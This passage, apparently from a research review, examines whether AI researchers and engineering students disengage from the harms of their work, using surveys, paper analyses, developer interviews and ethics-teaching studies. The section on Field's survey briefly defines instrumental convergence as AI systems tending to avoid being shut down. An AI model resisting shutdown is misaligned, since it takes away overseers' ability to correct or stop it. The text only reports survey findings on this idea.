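*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI behind today's chatbots, in May and June 2022. Respondents split almost exactly in half over the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They also predicted how their colleagues would answer, and were often wrong. For example, they underestimated how much their field valued work with other disciplines. This fits Cech's suggestion that people who care about social questions may stay quiet because they wrongly expect their peers to dismiss them, although she was writing about engineering students and justice.

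### Overstated, but still worth worrying about

Field wanted to learn why experts disagree about catastrophic risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship program that Field had attended.

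Participants rated nine statements. Seventy-seven percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks," and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated." Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. Some may tend to agree with whatever they read. But the two views are also compatible, since a structural engineer can believe that newspapers exaggerate the danger of bridges collapsing and still think that engineers should worry about it.

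Field attributes skepticism to unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts. He found that 63% of participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being shut down. People who knew the safety literature better were less likely to think that risks are overstated or that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

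If Field is right, many skeptics are unfamiliar with the arguments rather than disengaged. His evidence for this is weak, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and recruiting from a safety fellowship added people who were both worried and well read. Familiarity with the concepts also had almost no correlation (between −0.06 and 0.09) with agreement that researchers should be concerned, the statement closest to professional duty.

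Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the passages were too small to tell apart from chance. If lack of information were the main obstacle, one might expect the warnings to change opinions more. But only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, and a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing a field.

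### What the questions measure

Survey questions about AI measure at least four different things. The table gives two examples of each.

| What it measures | Statement or question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that a risk exists | AI will cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years (McClain and colleagues) | 20% extremely or very likely |
| Belief that a risk exists | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated (Field) | 43% agree |
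| Wish for more safety work or regulation in general | The US government will go too far, or not far enough, in regulating AI (McClain and colleagues) | 56% worry more about "not far enough" |
| Wish for more safety work or regulation in general | Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time (Field) | 17% agree |
| Sense of responsibility | The people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their real-world impacts (O’Donovan and colleagues) | Two-thirds agree |
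| Sense of responsibility | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field) | 77% agree |
| Reported action | Using AI at work without the employer's endorsement (Loakman and Lin) | 55% of practitioners who use AI at work |
| Reported action | Having used a chatbot (McClain and colleagues) | 98% |

Most survey questions are about beliefs. Six of Field's nine statements concern what AI is like, what it will become or how dangerous it is. Questions about general priorities are also common, and researchers usually give answers that favor safety. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, summarized by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Support for safety research is clearly broad, but TIME overstated it in a profile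 of Katja Grace, the lead author of a 2023 survey. Discussing that survey, the magazine reported that researchers all agree on the need to prioritize safety research, yet 17% of Field's sample think that safety work often wastes time.

Researchers can support safety research while leaving the work to others. The questions on responsibility come closer to measuring disengagement, but neither of the two in the table is about the respondent's own responsibility. A university researcher who agrees that "the people who create AI systems" should be held responsible may be thinking of OpenAI or Google. The UCL team was surprised by how many agreed, and the result is evidence against the idea that researchers blame only users, though agreement with a first-person statement would be stronger evidence.

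Answers to other questions about responsibility also don't show whether researchers feel responsible themselves. The team's summary of an earlier report on the same survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), notes that researchers and the public differ on who should make sure people use AI safely. It adds that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream," which would leave the early decisions to people like themselves. An expert at a private company told Pew's interviewers that companies have "a ton of responsibility" but doubted that it weighs heavily in their decisions about what to build and how fast to release it. The expert was describing employers, and someone can hold that view without feeling personally responsible.

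Questions about what respondents have done are even rarer. The only one Pew published was whether experts had used a chatbot. Loakman and Lin asked about the use of unapproved AI tools at work, which can affect others by exposing private data. More than half of the practitioners who used AI at work did so without their employer's endorsement, compared with 43% of the public. But an employer may never have considered the question, so this is weak evidence of carelessness. Cech and Finelli more usefully asked US engineers whether they had noticed an ethical problem at work and whether they had acted on it.

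Two hypothetical researchers illustrate why the difference matters. The first thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and she supports stricter laws and more funding for safety. At work she improves a model's coding ability, but she has never asked what it will be used for because the company has a safety team. The second thinks talk of catastrophe is silly and that AI regulation has gone too far. But he tests his medical model on patients unlike those in the training data, and last year he delayed a release because the model missed too many tumors in older women.

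In most of these surveys, a researcher who treats the consequences of her work as someone else's job could look concerned, while one who takes responsibility for them could look complacent. Researchers' stated concern and risk estimates therefore can't establish whether they are disengaged.

### The people who did not answer

About nine in ten of the people invited to the UCL, Pew and Field surveys did not take part. Pew's margin of error for its experts, about three percentage points, accounts only for random sampling. Differences between the people who replied and those who didn't could add a much larger error, which statisticians can't measure.

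Two-thirds of respondents to the UCL survey agreed that AI's creators should be held responsible, but the share among all the researchers invited would be only half if those who agreed were twice as likely to respond as those who didn't. Inviting more people would not fix this if the same kinds of people kept responding. O'Donovan and colleagues expect that people interested in such questions were more likely to respond.

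Researchers have long known that nonresponse can skew these surveys. More than a decade ago, Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed the 100 most-cited people in AI and warned them in the invitation that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion." *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints the invitation.

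People ignore email for many reasons, so researchers who don't answer a survey aren't necessarily disengaged, and their absence may not make the field look more concerned than it is. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, is deeply engaged with the social consequences of AI, but she did not answer the invitation to Grace's survey. She told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she generally doesn't reply when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard.

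Paying respondents can make a sample less skewed toward people interested in the topic, because a gift card also attracts those who aren't. Pew's first invitations brought in very few responses. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the team then tested a $25 gift card on 400 people and later offered it to everyone. It also rewrote the invitation to stress the topic's importance, which may have had the opposite effect by appealing to people who already cared.

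Researchers who do answer may give the reply that sounds best. Few professionals would tell a university research team that they don't care what their work does to people. Loakman and Lin collected only broad personal details so that respondents could contradict their employers' public positions without fear, but anonymity does less to counter people's wish to think well of themselves. That wish probably makes the answers about responsibility, which are the most relevant here, less trustworthy than those about, say, when AGI will arrive.

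### Few answers from the leading companies

Safety culture depends on people inside AI companies, and these surveys include few of them. Field's survey had 18 respondents from industry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk, but only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, one that builds the most advanced models. The survey is unusually relevant because participants rated how responsible different actors are for dealing with 24 risks. But nearly all of them had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so their answers can't show whether ordinary AI researchers care about it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers on whether AI could have experiences, recommends future surveys specifically of people developing frontier systems.

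In surveys that allow a comparison, researchers in industry seem somewhat less worried than those in universities. In the Pew survey, 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at colleges and universities. The UCL team found that researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But the two groups hardly differed on several other questions, including how companies should obtain training data.

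The gap in confidence could come from selection or from professional socialization, but employees may also trust their companies because they see precautions that outsiders don't.

We would need a panel study to tell these explanations apart, and none of the surveys described here followed the same researchers from one year to the next. Field questioned his participants twice, but only a few minutes apart. Loakman and Lin call for studies that track how views change as the technology advances. Without such data, we don't know whether training in machine learning makes people less concerned about public welfare, as Cech found for engineering, or whether any such change continues at work. To find out, researchers could ask students Cech's questions before they start a machine learning degree, repeat the questions every year into their first jobs, and keep surveying those who quit.

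## What AI papers and interviews with developers show

Unlike surveys, papers show what AI researchers mention about risk without being asked, and interviews let them explain their own part in a project. Highly cited machine learning papers from before 2020 almost never mentioned possible harm. In interviews, AI workers generally say that harm is important, but many believe preventing it is somebody else's job. Some who tried to prevent it found that they lacked the power to do so.

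### What highly cited papers leave out

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and graded how well the paper connected its work to a need in society and how far it considered possible harm.

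| How far the paper goes | Need in society | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Does not mention it | 68% | 98% |
| Mentions it only | 17% | 1% |
| Justifies or discusses it to some extent | 11% | 1% |
| Treats it thoroughly | 4% | 0% |

Such grades depend partly on the reader. Pairs of readers graded 40 of the papers, and their agreement was substantial (0.60 and 0.79 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

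The team also noted every quality the papers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

These figures are better evidence of what the field rewards than of what its members care about. Authors write conference papers to persuade reviewers and have little space, so someone who worried a lot about misuse might still leave it out. Many highly cited papers probably also present general methods, whose eventual uses are hard to list. But neither reason explains why at least 30 of the 32 papers that named a need in society mentioned no possible harm, since an author who can foresee a benefit to hospitals can usually foresee some risk to patients.

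The newest of these papers dates from 2019. NeurIPS now asks authors whether their papers discuss both positive and negative effects on society, but an answer can contain very little. In the form attached to *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), the justification describes the paper as "a deep benchmark analysis" and doesn't mention anyone the work might affect.

### Larger counts

Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, used software to classify 101,919 AI papers posted online between 2014 and 2024. The main research question concerned a social issue in 12% of the papers. The share was 8% for teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers, and 35% for teams that included someone from the social sciences or humanities but nobody from the natural sciences or medicine.

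Overall attention to society rose and fell over the decade without a clear trend, but who wrote about it changed. Teams made up only of computer scientists wrote 49% of the sentences about society in 2014 and 71% in 2024, although their share of all papers hardly changed. If overall attention had stayed flat, their papers would have devoted about 45% more of their text to society in 2024 than in 2014.

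That is some evidence against the idea that computer scientists are losing interest in social questions. It doesn't show that they think more about harm, because Markus and colleagues also counted papers that apply AI to problems such as healthcare. A paper on detecting tumors would qualify even if it didn't discuss the consequences of missing one. For the same reason, the 12% isn't comparable to the 2% of papers in which Birhane and colleagues found any mention of harm.

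*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended Birhane's approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision researchers still emphasized performance, generalizability and novelty. In AI subfields, abstracts came to mention seven of the ten tracked values more often. Jiang and colleagues think AI researchers now state their values more clearly, which is a reason to be cautious about such counts. Researchers may write more about fairness because they care more about it, or because they have learned to say why their work matters.

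### Who AI workers hold responsible

For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people in Australia who develop AI, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. All 21 considered ethics a critical part of their work, but they spread responsibility widely. They said that laws, employers and clients set the terms of a project, that users do unexpected things with the product, and that the system may change as it learns.

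The interviewees kept some responsibility, mostly for technical choices. One academic said there is always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it." A public-sector practitioner said the first question is whether something is legal, while whether it is ethical is "nice to think about." Another interviewee relied on their company's ethics but could not fully remember the company's motto.

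Some of this deference is reasonable. An academic who works on autonomous weapons cited just war theory, which addresses when violence is justified, and this looks more like a considered view than disengagement. Florman's argument that engineers should leave social ends to others would also support deferring to the law, and to clients within the law.

Clients often don't understand what they are deciding. One private-sector practitioner said that accountability doesn't come up in discussions with clients because "they don't understand what they don't understand." The practitioner therefore leaves the decision to a client who knows less about it. Deferring is defensible only if the practitioner first explains what could go wrong.

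### Work divided into modules

Programmers usually build large systems from modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work. This makes software easier to write and repair. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) argues that working this way also encourages developers to treat the people outside their module as not their responsibility.

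Researchers interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. All but one identified as men. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always saw dealing with it as the job of someone outside their team.

The developers' reasons for disengaging depended on how close they were to the final user. A researcher who had found a better way to optimize models said its possible applications were endless, and couldn't think of a misuse that didn't apply to machine learning in general. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation knew that translations could be biased but placed "the final responsibility" on the client who deployed the service. The technical lead of a company making virtual reality software for defense clients was closer to the users, but program managers stood between him and them,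 which he said let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects."

Employers and colleagues reinforced the habit. One engineer had no time in his working week for responsible AI and said that nobody above him had told him to worry about it. A university researcher said that conference audiences don't ask about ethical steps and usually just want results, which fits what Birhane and colleagues found in the papers.

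The same people could see harm in other settings. One struggled to answer when acquaintances asked whether his work in AI helped drones kill people, because he couldn't say it didn't. Others wanted their employers to tell them where their software ended up. A general lack of concern would not produce these reactions. These engineers seem to set aside the question of harm at work and return to it as friends, relatives or readers of the news.

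### Four handovers in one system

Widder and Nafus interviewed an engineer who had watched videos from a potential client who wanted to track garment workers. The client called the project "object tracking." The engineer saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realized that the system would report them as doing nothing when they took a break.

An invented system of the same kind shows how responsibility can disappear as work passes from one organization to the next. A university group films student volunteers sewing and folding cloth and publishes the videos as a dataset. A software company uses these videos and much other footage to train a base model that recognizes human actions, then gives the model away. A startup fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a narrower task) and sells the result to factories as "workflow analytics." One factory uses it to cut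 pay for every minute the software labels idle. A 60-year-old seamstress loses pay when she rests her hands. She also loses pay when she sews slowly, because the model learned what sewing looks like from quick 20-year-olds.

| Who | What they know | Why they stop there | What they fail to pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset group | All the volunteers were young. | They treated the volunteers properly, and the videos are only for research. | A warning that the data leave out older workers |
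| Base model company | The model is accurate on average. | It has endless uses, and nobody can check them all. | Error rates by age, which they never measured |
| Startup | The software cannot tell rest from idleness. | The client decides how to use the reports. | A warning against using the label to set pay |
| Factory | The label determines pay. | The supplier is the expert and must have tested it. | The seamstress's complaint, which never reaches anyone who could fix the model |

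Each reason in the third column is partly true. The base model company can't inspect every factory, but it could have measured error rates by age without knowing about any factory. The startup has the weakest excuse, because it knows what the label means and who is buying it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user of an AI system may not know its risks, and all three apply here. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably to protect commercial secrets, as the startup might with its test results. They may not realize that they have created a risk, as the dataset group did not. Or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' work is combined. Films of young people and a label for idle time are each harmless alone, but together they penalize an older worker for working more slowly. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according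 to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The factory would remain primarily responsible, but the startup could no longer avoid responsibility by blaming its client.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the usual result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain. Regulators do sometimes hold one participant responsible. The paper cites a $1 million fine that the US Federal Communications Commission imposed on Lingo Telecom, a phone company, for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice.

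In the real garment case, the engineer's team gave the project low priority until the client went away. That spared those workers temporarily but passed on no information. The client could take the same videos to another supplier, whose engineers might never watch them.

### Why researchers seldom look ahead

University researchers are often at the start of such a chain. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. Nine of the 20 worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively as part of their research. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

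Do and colleagues identified four beliefs that let researchers put the question off:

- Someone else, such as a policymaker or a senior colleague, will think about the consequences.
- The university's research ethics board will catch any problems.
- Research that aims to do good is unlikely to do harm.
- The work is too obscure or too early to have much effect.

The belief about ethics boards is mistaken. Boards in the United States protect the people who take part in a study, and federal rules bar them from reviewing its wider effects on society. Samuel, Chubb and Derrick interviewed 18 researchers in the United Kingdom and Canada who use AI to study public health, and found that they similarly separated the ethical responsibility of their research from its impact on society.

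Relying on colleagues can fail even within one laboratory, because a student and an advisor could each assume that the other had checked for bad consequences. Several junior researchers told Do and colleagues that they depended on their advisors to spot such consequences. Some faculty members believed that students were already prepared because most now take ethics courses.

The interviewees also had practical difficulties. They knew of no systematic method for predicting consequences, and academic careers reward fast publication. One natural language researcher's team released a demonstration expecting few people to try it. People made more than a million attempts to get it to misbehave, and the researcher spent nights repairing the system and answering critics.

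Eighteen of the 20 researchers had seen their work have unintended consequences, and 13 said this changed their later decisions. Three of those 13 dropped a project or an idea. People who thought consequences were no part of their job would not have changed their decisions because of them. Most of these researchers seem to have been ignorant of the consequences rather than indifferent to them, though they were partly to blame because they hadn't looked.

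One doctoral student's case is harder to excuse. The student worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the National Security Agency to spy on people. The student had not foreseen this, but accepted it because "that is kind of why they were funding us."

### Developers who object

Other developers notice a problem but can't fix it. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people, most of them experienced software engineers, about ethical concerns they had faced at work, and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Not all of the software involved AI.

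Whether an objection succeeded depended largely on how much of the business it threatened. One interviewee reported a fault in a program that simulated construction cranes, and the company investigated eagerly because there had recently been several serious crane accidents. He later objected to a feature that rounded map coordinates and would have wrongly denied some people insurance, and he suggested flagging borderline houses for a further check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in objecting because his concern was payday lending itself.

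Some developers managed to act on their concerns indirectly. A machine learning researcher worried about bias and surveillance in software that identifies people from their faces. He persuaded his managers to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, by arguing that the team was too small for the original plan. To a colleague in the meeting, he would have seemed to care only about staffing.

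Money and immigration status also limited what people could do. Some had savings or no dependents and could afford to quit. Foreign workers whose visas depended on their jobs risked having to leave the country. Resigning didn't always help, because the company might hire a replacement. A few projects did collapse when a key engineer left.

These accounts support the view that people in technology companies often stay silent because they lack power. They also show how powerlessness can lead to disengagement. After his defeat over the insurance feature, the engineer became cynical and tried not to get too involved in new jobs, so that he could leave more easily if someone asked him to do something unethical.

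Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had a concern, so their study can't show how common such concerns are. A newer survey, analyzed by researchers in Oslo, gives a rough idea. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of the 421 software developers surveyed in 2024 had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current employer. It adds that most would ignore the problem if put in a compromising position. Many developers evidently comply despite regret, so an employer can't assume that those who comply also approve.

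### Master's students about to start work

*Left on their Own* comes closest to linking engineering students with AI workers. It draws on interviews with 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large public university in the Midwest. The interviews were part of the research project that Goldenkoff and Cech have described. Nearly all the students had done internships, and almost half had held full-time jobs. The researchers interviewed 37 students in spring 2022 and 25 in spring 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

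Most students were impressed by AI and worried about it. They mentioned bias, privacy and energy use, but they worried most about what users might do, such as spreading misinformation or running scams. The researchers asked directly about ChatGPT and similar tools only in 2023, so the findings on those tools come from at most 25 people.

More than half felt unprepared to deal with an ethical problem at work, and many of them had never considered that they might face one. Others knew only the first step. One student would go to his managers, whom he trusted, but was unsure what he would do if they weren't receptive. A duty to notify the authorities is of little use if engineers don't know which authority to contact.

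Two-thirds of the participants in Goldenkoff and Cech's project wanted more training in AI ethics, while about a third seemed apathetic. One said he would be "furious" to pay for an ethics class. Another said an engineer should design a product and explain how to use it, and that misuse was not the engineer's concern. Some said the legal department or regulators would handle such things, they were too junior to matter, or their specialty was too abstract to affect anyone.

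Only about 12% of the invited students took part, but the invitation described a study of engineering education and the profession, which should have attracted fewer people with a special interest in ethics than an invitation to an ethics study. Three-quarters of the participants had grown up outside the United States, so some of their attitudes may have come from undergraduate programs in other countries.

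### How AI workers compare with engineering students

AI workers and engineering students explain their disengagement in similar ways. Both point to managers, lawyers and their own narrow specialties. Some AI researchers also separate algorithms from social issues in the way Cech calls depoliticization, although the people Do and colleagues interviewed mostly attributed that view to others. Some people in both groups also lost confidence. The engineer who stopped getting involved in his jobs resembles the Georgia Tech students who kept their values but came to doubt that they could change anything.

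AI workers seem more convinced than the students in Cech's panel that consequences matter. All of Do and colleagues' interviewees said they do, whereas the students came to rate understanding the consequences of technology as less important. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the students still rated consequences fairly highly after the decline, and it is harder to tell an interviewer that harm doesn't matter than to choose a lower rating on a survey.

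AI developers differ more clearly from other engineers in their distance from the people their work affects. The designer of a water meter knows that someone will drink the water. Someone who improves a general method for training models may have no particular users in mind, and the team that uses the method may never tell her who the users are. That distance makes it easy for developers to say that their part was too small or too remote to count. Engineering students in Howland's panel became less inclined to use that excuse, but dividing work into modules could undo the change by removing much of their contact with the people who depend on the result.

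Researchers in each study interviewed people at only one point in their careers, so the interviews can't separate selection from professional socialization. Widder and Nafus conducted their interviews before ChatGPT was released, but *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still draws on them to explain how responsibility gets lost.

None of these studies focused on the companies that build the most advanced models. Such a company may train the base model, build the product and sell it itself, which removes some handovers between firms but not those between its own teams. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how sharing responsibility among teams and levels of management can leave nobody answerable. An engineer at such a company who says that the safety team deals with misuse may well be right, so an interviewer would have to ask what she has told that team about her work to find out whether she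 is disengaged.

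## What ethics teaching has changed in students

Students usually finish an ethics module more interested in ethical questions and more confident that they can handle them. Their moral reasoning improves in some studies and stays the same in others, and few researchers have checked whether students later behave differently. Short modules taught inside technical courses have the best evidence, but most of that evidence comes from questionnaires that students filled in soon after the last lesson.

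### What the reviews say

In 2018, Hess and Fore reviewed ethics teaching in US engineering programs. According to Howland and colleagues' summary, courses differed widely in content and method, and many schools had no explicit focus on students' ethical development. Citing the same review, Frye and Streiner (2026) note in *Defining a Successful Engineering Career* that there is still little empirical evidence that the teaching works. An average effect across such courses would be hard to interpret because it would combine an hour on one case with a semester of philosophy.

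Studies of medical ethics teaching have similar problems. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* reviewed 26 quantitative studies. Eleven had a control group, eight followed people up months or years later, and five described assigning participants at random. Only one study had a control group, a follow-up, and measurements from before and after the teaching.

### Knowledge and reasoning

Students don't reliably learn more about engineering ethics during their degrees. Scores on an ethics test rose slightly in Howland's panel, but students in the earlier panel, at 18 institutions, showed no meaningful gain in knowledge. Neither study isolated the effect of a particular course.

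Researchers have more often tested reasoning, usually with the second version of the Defining Issues Test (DIT-2). Test-takers read moral dilemmas and choose which considerations they think matter most in deciding them. They score higher if they favor general moral principles over self-interest or simply following rules.

Howland and colleagues describe several studies that gave engineering students this test, with conflicting results. In one study, scores rose modestly after students watched a video about an engineering dilemma. In another, neither a full-semester ethics course nor a module in an engineering course improved scores significantly. A third found no significant difference between first-year students and seniors at one university.

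Ethics teaching may fail to raise students' scores on the DIT-2 partly because the test's dilemmas have nothing to do with engineering. A student who has learned when to report a faulty valve may reason no differently about whether a hungry man should steal food. Hess and others tested a graduate engineering class that taught a method for reasoning from ethical principles. Scores rose on the Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument, which is specific to the field, but not on the DIT-2. Perhaps the students learned to reason well only about engineering, which would still be useful. Or the engineering test may have resembled their coursework so closely that they knew what a good answer looked like.

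Students don't always improve on specialized tests, however. On another one, built around technical dilemmas in science and engineering, they improved in some ethics-related courses but not in others.

Small classes also make results erratic. With 30 students in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Few courses change moral reasoning that much, so some of the studies that found no effect may have missed a real one.

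Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily end disengagement, because students taking these tests are given a dilemma to think about. An engineer could score very well and still not notice that her own project raises a dilemma, or she could notice it and decide that it is the legal department's responsibility.

### Ethics modules in computing courses

Embedded ethics programs add short ethics modules to technical courses to teach students to notice ethical questions in their ordinary work. Two universities have published detailed evaluations of this approach.

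The most useful 2022 study of this approach comes from the University of Toronto, where Diane Horton and her coworkers added two ethics modules on pandemic contact-tracing software to a second programming course. Students argued for the interests of a stakeholder the instructors assigned them, such as health officials or people who cared most about privacy. Students in a different version of the course got no modules and served as the comparison group.

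Both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them. Somerset, in *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, gives the scores, which have a maximum of 42:

| Group | Students | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ethics modules | 217 | 28.14 | 32.39 | +4.25 |
| No modules | 624 | 27.87 | 28.21 | +0.34 |

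The students with modules gained 3.9 points more than the others, or nearly 0.6 standard deviations. That is more than twice the four-year decline in Cech's panel, though the two scales measure different things. Students weren't randomly assigned to the groups, and the comparison group had more women (38% against 24%) and more students whose parents hadn't been to college. But the groups started with nearly equal scores, so these differences probably don't explain much of the gain. General changes over the term don't explain it either, since they should have affected both groups.

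A drawback of the score is that it combines interest with confidence. A student who feels better able to discuss privacy doesn't necessarily care more about the people whose privacy is at stake.

Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, tested modules at Northeastern University in fall 2021. Each took no more than two class periods. In an artificial intelligence course, students discussed how self-driving cars should make trade-offs between lives and looked for sources of bias in automated decisions. They then spent about an hour at home analyzing one application, such as autonomous weapons, and listing everyone it might affect, including people who would never use it.

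The team wanted to counter beliefs it often met in class. Many students thought that technologies are neutral tools, that compliance boards should deal with any moral problems later, or that the law settles what is right. These beliefs closely resemble the reasons AI developers gave for leaving others to deal with harm.

Students rated their agreement with five statements on a scale of 1 to 5 before and after the module. The team hoped that agreement with the statement about the law would fall.

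| Statement, in brief | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values enter technology design at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 | <0.001 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | <0.01 |
| Any design choice the law allows is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 | <0.05 |
| Designers need experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | 0.1 |
| Before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to major in computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | — |

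The last statement serves as a check because it concerns the past, which a module can't change. Its ratings should have stayed the same, but they rose by 0.08, as much as the ratings for considering moral implications. Kopec and colleagues therefore compared each of the other changes with the change in the check. Only two results remained significant. The students had become more convinced that values enter into design and less convinced that whatever is legal is permissible.

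The students also started with less objectionable views than their teachers had feared. Before the module, 64% strongly agreed that designers should consider moral implications, so those students had no room to improve on that question. Either few students held the beliefs the module was meant to correct, or they already knew which answers sounded responsible.

### Learning the expected answer

Students' scores may rise after a course because they care more or because they have learned what their teachers want to hear.

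Suppose 100 students rate the statement that engineers should consider everyone affected by a design. Before the course, 50 agree and 50 are neutral. The course doesn't change how much any student cares about those people, but 15 of the neutral students recognize the statement as the main point of the lectures and tick "agree." Agreement rises from 50% to 65%, an increase that would easily reach statistical significance.

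A comparison group wouldn't expose the error. Students who never heard the lectures wouldn't know the expected answer, so their agreement would stay at 50%, and the false gain would look like an effect of the teaching. Random assignment wouldn't help either, because the students who were taught would still learn what to say. The Toronto result could contain the same error, even though the study had a comparison group.

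This can happen even when students answer honestly. A student who had never heard design called "value laden" might be neutral about the phrase in September and agree with it in October only because she has learned what it means. That could explain part of the largest change at Northeastern.

Kopec and colleagues reworded the points that the modules taught so that students wouldn't just recognize sentences from class. They also asked whether the module had improved students' programming skills, reasoning that students who wanted to please would say yes. The average answer was 2.58, below the midpoint, compared with 3.88 to 4.23 for statements that the module had made students better at noticing ethical issues, more appreciative of them, more motivated to address them and better able to find help.

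This rules out students who agree with everything, but not students who wanted to please an ethics teacher. Such students would say that the module had made them more ethical, as these students did, but would have no reason to claim that it had taught them to program. A more convincing test would avoid asking about ethics. For instance, an instructor in another course could set a design task months later and count how many students mention the people their design would affect.

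### Modules compared with philosophy courses

Frye and Streiner used Cech's three questions about a successful career, which no later panel had repeated. They surveyed first-year engineering students at seven universities in the United States, the Netherlands and China between 2021 and 2024, and asked what kind of ethics teaching the students had already received.

The next table gives odds ratios, with p-values in parentheses. An odds ratio of 1 means students with that kind of teaching gave the same ratings as students without it. If 50% of students without the teaching gave the top rating, an odds ratio of 1.76 would mean that about 64% of students with it did.

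| Ethics teaching | Professional and ethical responsibilities | Consequences of technology | How people use machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics content in other courses | 1.76 (<0.001) | 1.21 (0.045) | 1.49 (<0.001) |
| Ethics course for technical professions | 1.38 (0.10) | 1.15 (0.47) | 1.46 (0.04) |
| General ethics or philosophy course | 1.09 (0.51) | 1.03 (0.81) | 0.98 (0.84) |

Ethics content in other courses was associated with higher ratings on all three questions, while general philosophy courses were associated with hardly any difference. This pattern fits Cech's account of technical/social dualism. A philosophy class may leave students thinking that ethics is a separate subject, whereas an hour on ethics in a design course presents it as part of the job.

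The association is weakest for the consequences of technology, the question that bears most directly on disengagement. Correcting for the nine tests in the table lowers the significance threshold to about 0.006. The two strongest results for ethics content in other courses would still be significant, but the result for consequences would not.

A single survey can't establish Frye and Streiner's conclusion that modules raise students' concern. Like the surveys of working engineers, this one depends on what people remember being taught. The survey option "ethics content in other courses" was also vague, since it could mean a module in an engineering class or a debate in high school biology. These students were in their first year, so much of what they remembered may have come from high school.

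Differences between countries could also explain some of the pattern. American students gave the highest ratings on all three questions, followed by Chinese and then Dutch students, and country had a larger odds ratio than any kind of teaching. Of the 1,675 students, 1,040 were from the University of Pittsburgh. If they were also more likely to have encountered ethics in other courses, part of the apparent benefit of modules would be a difference between Pittsburgh and the rest of the sample. The tests behind the p-values don't adjust for country.

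The survey is part of a larger project that plans to follow students over time in all three countries. Frye and Streiner also recommend surveying the same students before and after ethics classes, which would solve most of the memory problem.

### Volunteering and community projects

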